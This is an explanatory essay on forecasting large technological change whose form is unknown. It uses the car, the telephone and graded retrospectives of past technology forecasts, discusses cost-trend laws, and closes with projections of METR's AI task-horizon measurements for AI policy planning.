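# Forecasting when change is likely but its form is not

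## Expecting a large change without knowing what it will look like

Most everyday forecasts concern familiar things. When a weather service predicts rain or a finance ministry predicts tax receipts, people already know what kind of thing to expect and want only the amount or the date. Some changes are harder to plan for because there are good reasons to expect something large but little evidence of which products, events or harms it will involve.

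An official preparing a British ministry for artificial intelligence in 2026 can expect a large change but doesn't know what form it will take. In the foreword to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that it is "clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030", but that how the transformation will unfold remains highly uncertain. Measurements support the first claim. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that the best systems can finish alone about half the time. That length rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. But the official cannot tell from these figures whether to expect unemployed accountants, attacks on hospital computers, cheaper drugs or all of these.

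Even the size of the change is uncertain. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A forecast of "profound" change is therefore fairly safe but vague.

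### Magnitude, timing and form

A forecast can be about the magnitude, timing or form of a change. Magnitude is how large the change is on some aggregate measure, such as cost, capability or the number of people affected. Timing is when the change reaches a given size. Form is which particular products, uses, events, actors and harms make up the change. A forecaster can do well on one of these and badly on the others, as the example of the motor car shows.

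In December 1900 the American magazine Ladies' Home Journal (1900) asked scholars and scientists what would happen in their fields before 2001. One prediction was that automobiles would be cheaper than horses were in 1900, and that farmers would own motor hay-wagons, ploughs and harrows. The forecast was right about the size of the change, as motors did replace horses on farms and elsewhere. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu estimated in a parliamentary debate that Britain had about 60,000 motor cars in 1908. The trade magazine Commercial Motor puts the number at under two million in 1950 and over 20 million by the mid-1990s.

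The forecast gave only a loose outer limit on timing. American registrations went from about 8,000 in 1900 to almost 500,000 in 1910, so a breeder of carriage horses who had counted on having a century to adapt would have been in trouble within a decade or two. The forecast was also wrong about the form of the change. The same article promised cities free from all noise, but ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018) lists congestion, accidents, sedentary lives and the loss of a great deal of land to roads and parking, none of which follows from the price of a car relative to a horse.

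The design of the car was just as hard to foresee. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) point out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study, that early makers had not settled whether a car should have three wheels or four, a steering wheel or a tiller, or an engine that ran on steam, electricity or petrol. One design became dominant only in the early 1920s. Lempert and his colleagues argue that no panel of experts, however knowledgeable, can reliably pick such winners in advance. An investor in 1900 who correctly expected cars to spread could still have lost everything on a steam-car company.

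As developers train AI models with more data and computing power, a standard measure of prediction error falls along a smooth curve. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) stress in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that it is harder to predict which abilities a model will gain along the way. Their early example is GPT-3, a 2020 language model that was much like its predecessors except in size, but turned out to be able to pick up new tasks from a handful of demonstrations.

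Forecasts of timing depend on the form of a change more than they seem to, because a date has to be the date of a particular event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. These events sound nearly the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart, and an official who asked only "when will AI be able to do everything?" could have been given either one. Many forecasters have moved to much earlier dates since the survey.

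### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The usual planning tools assume that someone can supply probabilities. A life insurer does not know who will die next year, but its mortality tables are good enough to set premiums. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word *risk* for cases like this and used *uncertainty* for unknowns that numerical probabilities describe poorly. The second kind is now often called Knightian uncertainty.

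Lempert, Popper and Bankes wanted a term for something broader. They borrowed the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow on climate policy and gave it a definition of their own. Uncertainty is deep, in their sense, when analysts have no answer on at least one of these matters, or when the people who share the decision disagree about it:

- the right model of how the important factors affect one another;
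- the probabilities to put on the key quantities in that model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

AI policy meets all of these conditions. People disagree about the model, for instance about whether AI research will speed up its own progress or run into shortages. They also disagree about the probabilities. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates and dangers. Values can differ as well, since a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently.

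An old objection is that the official can simply write down 30 per cent, because Bayesian decision analysts treat a probability as a degree of belief, and anyone can have a degree of belief about anything. This seems right as far as it goes, and Lempert and colleagues do not deny that a single person could do it. But if several parties must share the decision and each brings a different number, they argue, the analysis may stall before it produces any advice. If the parties do settle on a number, the plan that looks best for it may fail when something happens that nobody had put in the model. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes this second point again, arguing that some kind of transformation of society is now inevitable and that advice built on predictions can hinder good decisions about it.

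On this definition, deep uncertainty is partly a fact about a group of people, so it can shrink. The Government Office for Science defines it more loosely and pessimistically, as uncertainty in which even the range of possibilities is unknown and more data cannot resolve the matter. That is probably too strong for most questions an official faces. By the mid-1920s, for example, anyone could see that the petrol car had beaten the steam car. Information does arrive, but waiting for it has drawbacks.

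### Why form matters to people who must prepare

Knowing only that a change will be large is not enough to decide how to prepare for it, because most preparation is for something specific. Engineers build a flood wall to a certain height on a certain river, a vaccine works against one virus or a few, and a statute forbids conduct that its drafters could describe.

Governments have long tried to deal with this uncertainty through technology assessment, an organised study of what a technology may become and what effects it may have, made to inform policy. Britain's Royal Commission on motor cars, which reported in 1906, did this decades before the term existed. Its members heard a great deal about dust, and found that a car raised little of it below 10 mph and far more between 12 and 20 mph. According to Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions*, they proposed dropping the general 20 mph limit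 for light cars and setting a 12 mph limit in towns, villages and other places that called for caution.

Two years later, peers debating the matter were also concerned about dust (Hansard, 1908). Lord Willoughby described a market gardener at Brentford whose produce it had ruined. He also cited a count from newspaper reports of 932 motor accidents in 1907, in which 215 people were killed. Lord Montagu replied that motor vehicles covered some 500 million miles a year and that about 1,000 accidents was not unusual for that distance. The concern about dust was reasonable, because it was a real and immediate harm that fell mostly on people too poor to own a car. Montagu correctly expected new road surfaces to solve it soon. The lasting harms were the ones on ACOLA's list, and driving more slowly through villages would have done little about most of them.

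A retrospective is a later check of a forecast or assessment against what happened. In this case, it would have to include good marks for the physics of dust and separate, poor marks for any reader who expected dust to be cars' main effect on Britain.

Present-day law has the same difficulty. The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" from AI by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on health, safety, rights and society. Kolt and colleagues object that this definition largely ignores the unpredictable harms that arise when one failure sets off others in connected systems. In the drafters' defence, a firm can hardly obey a duty to prevent what nobody can foresee, and a court would struggle to enforce it. Kolt and colleagues accept that rules that try to list every contingency will fall short, and they see some merit in open-ended standards.

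### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until the form of a change is clear can be a serious mistake, as the British technology scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980. His argument, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, is that people can control a young technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

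Entrenchment causes the second half. People arrange their lives around a technology, and firms and workers come to depend on it. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in a technology's continued use form around it. This happens early. When Britain had only 60,000 cars, Lord Montagu was already warning the Lords that drastic legislation would hurt many workers and a large amount of capital. The same warning carried far more weight once there were 20 million cars, and suburbs and supermarkets that people could reach only by road.

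Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. He thought that features such as long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure make this cost high, and he found them in nuclear power, tower blocks and the space shuttle. He therefore advised decision-makers to keep several options open, take small steps where they can, and prefer choices that they can reverse cheaply, none of which requires predicting the future correctly.

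The case for acting can weaken over time even as the evidence improves. Kolt and colleagues compare AI rules to pandemic lockdowns and border closures, which do the most good before anyone has full information and much less once the disease is everywhere. Bengio and colleagues describe a current "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so conclusive data may arrive too late to protect anyone.

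Acting early also has risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that early measures can entrench interventions that do not work. When Lord Willoughby proposed banning the horn to make reckless motorists slow down, Montagu answered that Paris had tried it and its streets had become no safer. Sarma and colleagues add that premature AI rules may favour large firms over small ones and discourage an unknowable amount of research. They also note that the threat of a severe enough catastrophe can be used to justify almost any amount of spending.

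Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early rule costs 1 unit, a late repair costs 10, and the rule makes the repair unnecessary only if it addresses the harm that actually arrives. If the rule has a one-in-four chance of addressing the right harm, it saves 2.5 units on average and is well worth its cost. If the chance is one in twenty, it saves half a unit on average and is not worth its cost. The break-even point is one in ten. Not knowing what form the change will take therefore weakens the case for acting early, because it lowers the odds that the action addresses the right harm. People who disagree about those odds may still agree that early action is more worthwhile if it costs less or would help against several different harms.

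### Methods for planning from this position

Planners have several methods for such cases, and each answers a different question. Retrospectives of old technology assessments help them judge how far to trust forecasts of magnitude, timing and form. Trend extrapolation estimates how big a change will be and roughly when it will come, on the assumption that a measured quantity will keep changing at its past rate. Probability forecasts assign a probability to each possible outcome of a defined question, such as whether a particular event will happen by a particular date. In scenario planning, planners write coherent descriptions of possible futures, usually without probabilities, to explore the different forms the change might take. In robust decision making, they search, usually by computer, for a plan that performs acceptably across many futures, even if it is the best plan in none of them.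 They can also decide in advance when to change a plan by choosing signposts, which are indicators to watch, and triggers, which are the values at which they have agreed to act. General-purpose preparation provides things worth having whichever event comes, such as spare hospital capacity or a team that can respond to any computer failure.

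## How well past technology assessments did

Researchers have checked several large collections of old forecasts against what happened. The best-known collection comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to long-range forecasting. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely to arrive before the end of the century.

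### Grading the 1967 list

After the century ended, Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities judge the list of 100 forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the procedure. Each expert worked alone and marked every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 3 for something that had not happened but still might. Albright averaged the marks and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 forecasts were accurate by this standard.

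Albright divided the list into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts were correct in computers and communication, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other fields, which included defence, aerospace, health, materials and the environment. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming more capable and cheaper in 1967, at steady rates that a forecaster could project.

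The judges gave their highest marks to the forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. They gave their lowest marks to the forecasts of human hibernation for months, human hibernation for hours, cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power.

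Whether 45 per cent is a poor score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. They also gave a second list of 25 less likely innovations, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser calculates that this means probabilities from about 17 to 83 per cent, so each item on the main list must have had a probability above 83 per cent. On that reading, they expected more than 80 hits and got about 45. The reading relies on a few loosely worded sentences, and Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but few readers in 1967 can have taken "very likely" to mean about a 45 per cent chance.

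### How the forecasts went wrong

The share of misses does not show whether a forecaster was wrong about the size of a change, its date or its form.

Some assessments correctly predicted the size of a change but not the device that would bring it. Kahn and Wiener expected computers to be generally available to homes and businesses, and by 2000 they were. But one item on their list had people paying for metered time on shared machines, and most people bought their own instead. A company that had built big computer centres to serve households could have fared as badly as an investor in steam cars. Experts in a 1982 American study similarly expected digital services to reach homes through teletext and videotex, systems that put pages of text on a television or terminal. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* gives them credit, but that world reached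 most people through personal computers and phones.

Kahn and Wiener predicted cheap, high-capacity, worldwide communication, but said only that it would "perhaps" use satellites, lasers or light pipes. Light pipes, now called optical fibres, ended up carrying most of the traffic.

A forecaster can also name the right device and get the date badly wrong. Steven Schnaars describes the history of the fax machine in his book *Megamistakes*, in passages reproduced in the LessWrong post *quote dump for megamistakes*. Optimists expected a large market about two decades before one appeared. After prices fell, small businesses and consumers started buying, and sales reached nearly 300,000 machines in 1987. Being right about the product did not help any firm that ran out of money before the market appeared.

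Whether a prediction counts as a date error depends partly on when someone checks it. Cloud services made it common again to pay for metered time on someone else's computer, so a judge grading that prediction today might mark it correct but late.

Some forecasts failed because people did not use a technology as expected, even though it existed or could have been built. Nuclear explosives were plentiful in 1967, and Kahn and Wiener expected engineers to use them for excavation, mining and power generation. Apart from tests and a Soviet programme, governments kept them as weapons. Kahn and Wiener also listed automated grocery and department stores, which engineers could probably have built well before 2000, but few shoppers wanted them. Their forecast of human hibernation failed simply because nobody learned how to do it.

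Even some of the successful forecasts gave little information about the form that change would take. The laser item listed sensing, measuring, communication, cutting, welding and several other functions, and the judges ranked it among the four best. By 2000 the lasers most people owned were in compact disc players and printers, but a record company executive could not have predicted the compact disc from the 1967 list.

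Errors about how a technology will be used may be the hardest to avoid. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and technical expertise made little difference to either.

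### What people expected of the telephone

The telephone is a good example of why a technology's effects are so hard to foresee. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led a study of early forecasts about it. The study grew out of seminars for the telephone's centenary in 1976 and became the 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*. Pool called it a retrospective technology assessment. His group collected predictions from 1876 to the Second World War about the telephone's effects on society, compared them with what happened, and asked why some people had predicted better than others.

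Elon University's *1870s – 1940s: Telephone* lists many forecasts of the telephone's effects. People expected it to strengthen democracy, take business from the post, let families and firms move out of the cities, help doctors and the police, help criminals, ease loneliness, damage the art of writing and bring about world peace.

Elon University's writers note that people later made almost exactly the same predictions about the internet. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) builds on Pool's work to study internet forecasts. The resemblance could mean that the telephone and the internet had similar effects, or that people have the same hopes and fears about any new way of communicating. If the second explanation is right, a forecaster could have made several correct predictions about the telephone without knowing much about telephones.

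The most instructive mistake was about what a technology would be used for. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* recounts that many people first saw the telephone as a way to send performances to an audience. At the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876, Alexander Graham Bell impressed the judges with Hamlet's soliloquy. In the first transmission from Boston to New York, an organist played "Yankee Doodle" to a room of listeners. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that offered news, share prices and reports from parliament by day, and theatre, concerts and lectures in the evening. It gained more than 6,000 subscribers.

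Those subscribers show that people did want to hear concerts at home, and a few decades later radio gave them that more cheaply. An investor in telephone wires who relied on the forecast would have backed the right device for the wrong use. But a theatre owner worried about losing the audience would have found it well worth having, because it correctly predicted that people would listen at home, even though it got the device wrong.

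Some people underrated the telephone because they judged it against existing alternatives. In 1878 William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, thought Americans needed telephones more than the British did, because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. This was sensible at 1878 prices. William Orton, who ran the telegraph company Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 when his company's message traffic had more than quadrupled in ten years. The Bell company had nearly 600,000 telephones by 1900 and 5.8 million by 1910.

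Some of the best forecasts came from people who were building the system. In an 1878 letter to the organisers of a new telephone company, Bell described wires running from houses, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them. This was a fair description of a telephone exchange, written when exchanges had barely begun. To advise a company, Bell had to think about who would pay for the service and what the company would have to build for them. By contrast, Pool's group found forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime among journalists and reformers, but not among telephone developers or police experts.

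But people who understood the device still misjudged its value or its effects. Elisha Gray, who came within hours of beating Bell to the patent office, wrote in 1875 that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". John Carty, an AT&T engineer, correctly suggested in 1891 that telephones might one day work without wires, but he also expected a world telephone system to make a common language necessary and to join everyone on Earth in one brotherhood. Wise's finding seems to apply even to one person's forecasts, since Carty predicted the technology well and its effects poorly.

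Bell's letter may also be unrepresentative. People kept it and still quote it because the company succeeded, and nobody has collected the letters of equally confident inventors whose devices failed. Stories about bad forecasters have the same problem. Many histories quote a Western Union report that calls the telephone idiotic, but Wondermark's *True Stuff* traces the text to a 1968 journal, whose contributor had pieced it together from two differing versions. Researchers who want to know how good forecasts usually are have therefore turned to larger samples.

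### Experts, trends and the difference between whether and when

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at nine attributes that might affect a forecast's accuracy. They counted a forecast as a success if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

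In a study by Fye and colleagues, only the method and length of a forecast significantly affected its accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the study's success rates as about 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 per cent for longer ones. Quantitative methods, such as projecting a measured trend, were the most accurate overall, but expert forecasts had the highest number of predicted events that eventually happened, on time or not. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

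A chemist or an engineer can have a sense of what is possible without knowing when it will happen. Extending a trend line gives a date, but only for quantities that someone has been measuring.

Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, then ran a larger test. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 16 documents with forecasts of ten years or more, including Kahn and Wiener's book, *Limits to Growth* and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The documents contained 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, and Mullins's team could establish the outcomes of 435. They dropped 12 with extreme errors and graded the remaining 423 by the same 30 per cent rule. The table gives the results for the five methods with reasonably large samples.

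| Method | Forecasts | Happened on time | Happened at all | Average error in years, for events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 |

The results for dates fit the earlier ones reasonably well. Forecasts from quantitative trends and models were off by about five years on average, and expert forecasts by about ten. The results for whether events happened were the reverse of the earlier ones. Only a third of the events experts forecast had happened, compared with about two-thirds of those forecast from trends.

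This is weaker evidence against experts than it looks, because nearly all of their forecasts came from one document, a 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. The forecasts from quantitative trends came from three documents with very different records. NASA's *Outlook for Space* was right 68 per cent of the time, and a United Nations report on agriculture was right 20 per cent of the time. Comparing the methods here therefore largely means comparing a few documents on different subjects. At long range, neither the claim that experts are better at forecasting whether a change will happen nor the opposite claim has solid support.

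Forecasts from trends, models and scenarios did better than an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21 per cent of the time, but experts were right 17 per cent of the time. Mullins still concluded that every method did better than guessing. The statistical test was for whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, and Mullins treated the lack of clear evidence for this as a sign that the method was better.

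Mullins also found no decline in accuracy with distance. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34 per cent of the time, and those longer than 20 years succeeded 37 per cent of the time. But the 30 per cent rule is much more lenient for long forecasts, allowing a window of about seven years for a ten-year forecast and 19 years for a thirty-year one. Mullins calculated that a blind guess would succeed 12 per cent of the time at ten years and 32 per cent at thirty, so the ten-year forecasts beat guessing by a much wider margin.

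Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, agrees with the common view that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic, but counts computers and wireless telephones among the exceptions. Fye and Mullins both found that forecasters were as likely to set the date too late as too early. The two views may be compatible, because researchers can calculate an error in years only for events that happened. A prediction of human hibernation, though far too optimistic, is therefore left out of the average.

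### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti reached a much more favorable result. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, a US Army project and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, such as that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and the average grade was 0.76.

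The forecasters did better on information technologies than on weapons and vehicles. The 38 statements about cyber and electronic warfare, sensing, and command systems averaged 0.87. The 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, and the ones in that group about weapons for targets in direct view averaged only 0.50.

Kott and Perconti's score of 0.76 is not directly comparable with the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if, by 2020, a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any developed country. They did not consider how close the forecast came to the right year, or whether any army had adopted the system, because adoption depends on politics and wars as well as engineering. Their score therefore mainly measures how well forecasters predicted what engineers could build.

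The standard was also easy to meet in some cases. A 1996 report predicted a stealthy cruise missile several years after the US Air Force had received its first ones. On harder questions the forecasters contradicted one another. The novelist predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, while the scholar predicted that no ground or air platform would have one. Both predictions counted toward the group's average score, which would not have helped a procurement officer in 2000 who had to choose between them.

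Neither Mullins nor Kott and Perconti graded any reports by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995 and is the body most closely identified with technology assessment. Many of its reports laid out policy options for Congress to choose from, and these cannot be graded right or wrong as dated predictions can.

### How far to trust the scores

Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study and was disappointed. In a review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more, Muehlhauser concludes, for several reasons, that past exercises offer little to learn from.

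Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, RAND experts expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the early internet qualifies, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. The same experts predicted "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or a good supply of ordinary ones.

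Researchers have used different rules to score hedged forecasts. Mullins excluded any forecast that something "may" or "could" happen. Kott and Perconti instead rewrote "it is possible, if research succeeds" as a statement that the technology would be available. They also left out statements too vague to assess. The same set of forecasts could therefore get a different score under each set of rules.

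Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good result for forecasts made with 50 per cent confidence but a poor one for forecasts made with 90 per cent. Kahn and Wiener's loose remarks about their own confidence are useful because they are among the few clues available. They point to serious overconfidence, although two forecasters are too few to represent the profession.

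The lack of a baseline is probably the most damaging objection. Nobody in 1967 asked a sample of ordinary engineers about the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell how many of the 45 hits were obvious at the time. Mullins tried to substitute a random guess, which Muehlhauser does not find convincing. The stealthy cruise missile shows why a baseline matters. Muehlhauser adds that most forecasters had little reason to try hard, since in most cases nobody seems to have had a definite plan to check their work.

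Hindsight is another problem, although Muehlhauser does not list it. Graders know what happened, so they are probably tempted to read a vague forecast as a description of it. Albright's judges disagreed widely about how many forecasts had come true. When Kott and Perconti's graders disagreed, the two researchers decided the mark themselves, giving extra weight to the graders they considered most knowledgeable. Both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which uses long-range forecasts to plan its work. Pool, who was more sympathetic than most to failed forecasters, thought that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction".

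These objections apply most strongly to the headline percentages. The figures of 14, 45 and 76 per cent for forecasters' accuracy are not comparable, because they depend so much on which forecasts were chosen and how they were graded. The objections matter less for comparisons within one collection, where the same people graded both groups of forecasts by the same rules. The most believable result is therefore that forecasts about computing and information technology were more accurate than others. Albright found this in a list from 1967, and Kott and Perconti found it in military forecasts from the 1990s. Fye and colleagues found the same for forecasts about computers and robots. Part of the gap could still come from wording, since "pervasive business use of computers" is easier to satisfy than "inexpensive and reasonably effective" missile defence.

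Fye's study and Mullins's both found that quantitative methods did better on dates, so that finding deserves some trust, though not much for any particular subject. Wise's finding that people foresee technologies better than their effects also comes from a comparison within one collection, in a single study of Americans before 1940, but the telephone forecasts fit it well.

All of these researchers started from the forecasts, so they could count predicted things that never came but not things that came without being predicted. For someone who expects a large change but does not know its form, this is the biggest gap in their work. Kott and Perconti acknowledge it as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and point out that a country that fails to anticipate a critical weapon may face a catastrophic surprise. To measure such failures, a researcher would have to list the technologies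 that mattered in 2020 and then search the forecasts of the 1990s for each of them.

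## Extrapolating trends: forecasting the size of a change

Extending a trend line partly avoids the need to predict surprises. A forecast that computing will be ten times cheaper in a decade allows for whatever inventions make it so, including those nobody has thought of yet. Albright credited steady trends of this kind for the accuracy of the computing forecasts.

Picking the inventions themselves is harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the breakthrough technologies chosen by MIT's magazine Technology Review were poor forecasts. It suggests watching instead for technologies that are already improving quickly, as computer chips did for decades.

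### Why a total can be steadier than its parts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 teams are each working on a way to make solar panels 1 per cent cheaper, and that each has a one-in-five chance of succeeding this year. Any one team will probably fail, but about ten should succeed. In most years the number will be between 7 and 13, so panels will get roughly 7 to 13 per cent cheaper, whichever teams succeed.

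Total progress is steady because one improvement can make up for the lack of another and the teams succeed or fail independently. If all the teams depend on the same supply of pure silicon, a shortage slows them all at once and the trend changes.

Whole designs can replace one another in the same way. Computers went from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and an engineer in 1950 could have projected cheaper computing without imagining an integrated circuit. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write that "every technology has its own story" about why its cost rose or fell in a given year, but they found they could project long-run costs without knowing those stories.

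### Two laws for falling costs

Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow about 40 per cent a year. Researchers have since generalised Moore's law to the costs of many technologies:

cost in year t = cost in year 0 × e^(μt)

Here μ (mu) is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs are falling. It differs greatly between technologies. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 money) and $0.82 in 2013. Since 1980 the price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year, halving roughly every six and a half years. The price of coal has no trend over 150 years, and the cost of nuclear electricity generally rose.

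Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, with production in place of time:

cost = cost of the first unit × x^(−w)

In this formula, x is the number of units produced so far, and w measures how fast makers learn. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by about 20 per cent. The Model T Ford followed Wright's law quite well for a time, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

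Both laws can be true of the same technology. If total production x grows at a steady rate g, as e^(gt), Wright's formula turns into Moore's with μ equal to −wg. But it matters for policy which law describes the real cause. If Wright's does, a subsidy that doubles production will bring the price down sooner, whereas if Moore's does, the government could get the same price by waiting.

### Testing the laws on past data

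Researchers test such laws by hindcasting, which means taking the data up to some past year, forecasting the years that followed, and comparing the forecast with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for six proposed laws, using the costs and production of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found it only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's usually was too, and in the same direction. So these tests are little help to a government wondering whether a subsidy will work.

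For someone preparing for a large change, the likely size of the forecast error matters more than which law is slightly better. Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the error is likely to be for Moore's law. Earlier studies had usually assumed that costs vary randomly around a fixed trend line, so a bad year has no effect on later ones. Farmer and Lafond instead assumed that shocks accumulate. In their model, the logarithm of each year's cost is the previous year's logarithm plus a constant μ and a random shock.

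Two errors then build up as the forecast reaches further ahead. One comes from the shocks. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the shocks over τ (tau) years add up to a variance of K² × τ. The other comes from μ, which the forecaster has to estimate from past data. With m past yearly changes to go on, the variance of that estimate is K²/m, and projecting it over τ years multiplies this by τ². Putting them together gives:

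typical error (in logarithms) = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

If a technology's cost has fallen about 10 per cent a year over 20 years of data, with yearly shocks of about 15 per cent, the typical error in a forecast one year ahead is about 15 per cent. Twenty years ahead, the central forecast is about 14 per cent of today's cost, and the typical error is a factor of 2.6 either way. That gives the cost roughly a two-in-three chance of being between about 5 and 35 per cent of today's. The range is wide, but a buyer can still rely on the product being much cheaper. When the forecast period is longer than the period covered by the data, most of the error comes from estimating the trend slightly wrong.

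Farmer and Lafond checked their error estimates by hindcasting 53 technologies. Once they allowed for shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next, which widens the forecast range, the errors for different technologies and horizons fitted a single pattern. This let them put a probability on a single case, such as a roughly 5 per cent chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Some of the technologies had sudden breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to stop the method working.

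Meng and colleagues (2021) compared models of this kind with expert estimates for six energy technologies. They generated forecasts from past years and checked them against actual costs in 2019, which fell within the models' 5th-to-95th percentile range much more often than within the experts'. Nearly all the middle estimates from both models and experts were too high, so even the models underestimated progress. Experts have also underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three, though the two researchers would still use expert opinion alongside trends.

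These tests cover only technologies with a cost record, often just 15 or 20 data points long. People are probably more likely to keep records for technologies that succeed, so the results may make the method look more accurate than it is. The tests also cover only cost, and it is harder to find a well-defined number for the ability of an AI system than for the price of a solar panel.

### An AI example: the length of tasks

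The best-known attempt is METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it. METR hires skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It runs each AI system six times on every task, fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that it works for 12 hours.

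The Government Office for Science cites a rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours between March 2024 and February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, roughly one every three months. Another year at that rate would bring nearly four more doublings and a horizon of about 180 hours by February 2027, which is more than a month of full-time work.

This projection depends heavily on the trend's starting date. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from the same 12 hours, the historical rate gives about 40 hours by February 2027, and the 2025 rate gives about 78 hours.

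It also depends on the 12-hour estimate, which had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Repeating the two-point calculation with those limits gives anything from about 50 hours to 2,400 hours, which is more than a year's work. That range overstates the uncertainty about the pace, because a careful analyst fits a line through many models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

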